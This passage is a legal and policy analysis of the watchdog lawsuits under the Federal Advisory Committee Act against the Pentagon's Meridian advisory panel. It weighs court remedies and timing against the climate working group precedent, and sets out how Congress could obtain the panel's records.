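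*Pena* creates a problem for CREW and Public Citizen because they say they are missing information, and an order barring Hegseth from using a report would not give them any. POGO has a better argument for such an order because it claims that the panel excludes its point of view, and that exclusion does the most damage when the Pentagon acts on the panel's advice.

A use injunction would also be much harder to enforce against the Pentagon than it was against the Fish and Wildlife Service. The service had to publish its reasons for listing a fish, so a court could check whether it had relied on the forbidden report. But the Pentagon makes many of its weapons choices in internal budget discussions. If Hegseth asked for more autonomous drones next year, he could truthfully say he had wanted them before Meridian began. An injunction also couldn't make Emil Michael forget what he has heard from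 the panel.

Judge Jackson could reduce this problem with a narrower order. For example, she might forbid the Pentagon from citing the report to justify spending, or from formally adopting it until a lawful committee had reviewed it.

### If the judge rules before 28 January

Judge Jackson would have the most remedies to choose from if she ruled for the watchdogs early. She could halt the panel before it finished advising the Pentagon, and would not have to decide what to do with a finished report.

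The date of an order would affect whether the full panel could meet lawfully by 28 January. The GSA's rules, as rewritten in December 2025, require a seven-day wait for filing a charter and another for calling a meeting. If the waits ran one after the other, they would take 14 days, so an order issued after 14 January would come too late. An order in mid-December would leave time, but the Pentagon would have to hurry to consult the GSA and choose any new members.

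Hegseth could also move the deadline, because he set it and no statute requires it. This weakens any claim that an injunction would destroy the project. A two-month delay would be short compared with the 10 to 20 years the study is supposed to look ahead. The Pentagon could still appeal and ask the higher court to suspend the order, which might let the panel finish before that court ruled on the appeal.

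Judge John Bates faced much the same situation in 2020 with Attorney General Barr's policing commission. He found that the commission had violated FACA and ordered it to stop work until it complied, but it had already drafted most of its report. About a month later he allowed the government to publish the report as long as it carried a notice about the violation, and the government did so that December. Judge Jackson could adopt the same compromise, which would leave Hegseth free to read the advice while warning other readers how the Pentagon had obtained it.

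The court could also rule for the Pentagon before January. That would end the FACA claims unless the watchdogs won on appeal, and the panel could finish its work in private.

### If the report comes first

The climate working group is the best recent example of a court ruling on a committee that had already reported. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, chose five researchers in 2025 to write a report challenging mainstream climate science. The Energy Department published it on 29 July, according to S&P Global, as the EPA proposed to repeal its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The EPA's proposal cited the report 22 times, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law*.

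The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued two weeks later and almost immediately asked for a quick ruling. The table shows how long they waited, and when Judge Jackson would reach the same points if she matched that pace after the watchdogs' motion.

| Step | Climate case | Days after the motion | Same pace for Meridian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion for a quick ruling | 14 August 2025 | 0 | 16 November 2026 |
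| First ruling on FACA | 17 September 2025 | 34 | 20 December 2026 |
| Order to release disputed records | 23 January 2026 | 162 | 27 April 2027 |
| Final judgment | 30 January 2026 | 169 | 4 May 2027 |

The shutdown caused some of the delay, so Judge Jackson could well be faster. But even without the shutdown, the climate plaintiffs would probably have waited longer than the 73 days between the watchdogs' motion and Meridian's deadline.

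In his 17 September ruling, Judge Young rejected the government's argument that the climate group had only exchanged facts with officials. He pointed out that the group's report recommended an approach to climate policy and that Wright had invited the members himself. Both points help the watchdogs, since Hegseth asked for recommendations and named the co-leads. But the climate case involved no contractor like MITRE, so the ruling does not address the Pentagon's main defence.

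Judge Young also refused a preliminary injunction that day. The plaintiffs wanted the group's records before the EPA stopped accepting public comments on its proposal. Young held that missing that date would not harm them irreparably, because they could get the documents later and use them to challenge the EPA's final decision in court.

The Meridian watchdogs could argue that their position is worse. The Pentagon doesn't normally ask the public to comment before it decides to develop a weapon, and a group such as Public Citizen would rarely have standing to challenge the purchase. If the records arrive after the Pentagon has made its choices, the watchdogs may have no later case in which to use them. In his order, Judge Young cited a 1989 dispute in which a judge in Washington granted Public Citizen urgent relief under FACA. In 2017, voting-rights lawyers sought similar relief over a presidential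 commission on election fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2017), they asked for in-person public access to a meeting and for certain records. The judge denied their request.

By January 2026 the climate plaintiffs and the government were mainly arguing about remedies and withheld records. Government lawyers opposed further disclosure on 14 January, according to a docket published by the Environmental Defense Fund, but Judge Young ordered some of it nine days later. The plaintiffs published a large collection of emails and other documents almost at once. House Science Committee Democrats, who were already hostile to the report, said in *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Climate Working Group Sham* (2026) that the records showed ideological bias and a lack of scientific rigour.

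In a more limited final judgment, Judge Young declared that FACA had applied to the group and that the government had remedied the plaintiffs' injury by disclosing the records, according to the Climate Litigation Database. He dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had violated FACA. The database's summary of the judgment mentions no ban on using the report. The EPA still completed the repeal two weeks later, relying mainly on legal arguments instead of climate science. The lawsuit may have made the report less attractive to cite.

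If Judge Jackson followed this example after January, CREW and Public Citizen would get most of what they need as researchers, but POGO would get little for its complaint about balance. The Pentagon could also start acting on the recommendations in the months before a ruling. An injunction against using them might by then disrupt contracts and budgets as well as the study.

The climate report was long and fully public, and more than 85 outside scientists published a rebuttal soon after it appeared. Meridian's public report is much shorter, so its critics would depend more on the release of drafts and minutes.

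### What Congress could obtain

A congressional committee can demand documents and testimony from the Pentagon, MITRE or the panel's members without waiting for Judge Jackson to rule, whether or not FACA applies. The exemptions that let agencies withhold records from the public do not apply to its requests. Members of Congress could ask for the Pentagon's order to MITRE, the list of people who sent the invitations, and any conflict-of-interest agreements that Musk and Luckey signed. They could also ask to read the classified annexes.

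Democrats will gain more power to do this when the new Congress meets in January. Representative Jamie Raskin, the expected chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, has already called for records about a reported Pentagon loan to Hadrian Automation, which has an executive on the Meridian panel. The loan could be up to $15 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Trump Lawyer Calls Out 'Trump Family Crime Syndicate'*. The Pentagon disputes that figure and denies that politics influences such deals.

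President Trump has directed federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work and to coordinate their responses with it, Defense Daily reported. The order appears to cover MITRE, SpaceX and Anduril. If they refuse to answer Congress, a committee can subpoena them, but enforcing a subpoena in court can take years. The House subpoenaed the former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and did not question him until June 2021.

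Congress can apply pressure more quickly because the Pentagon needs its approval to spend money. It could refuse to fund a programme that Meridian recommends until the Pentagon discloses who proposed it and whether that person's company could bid.
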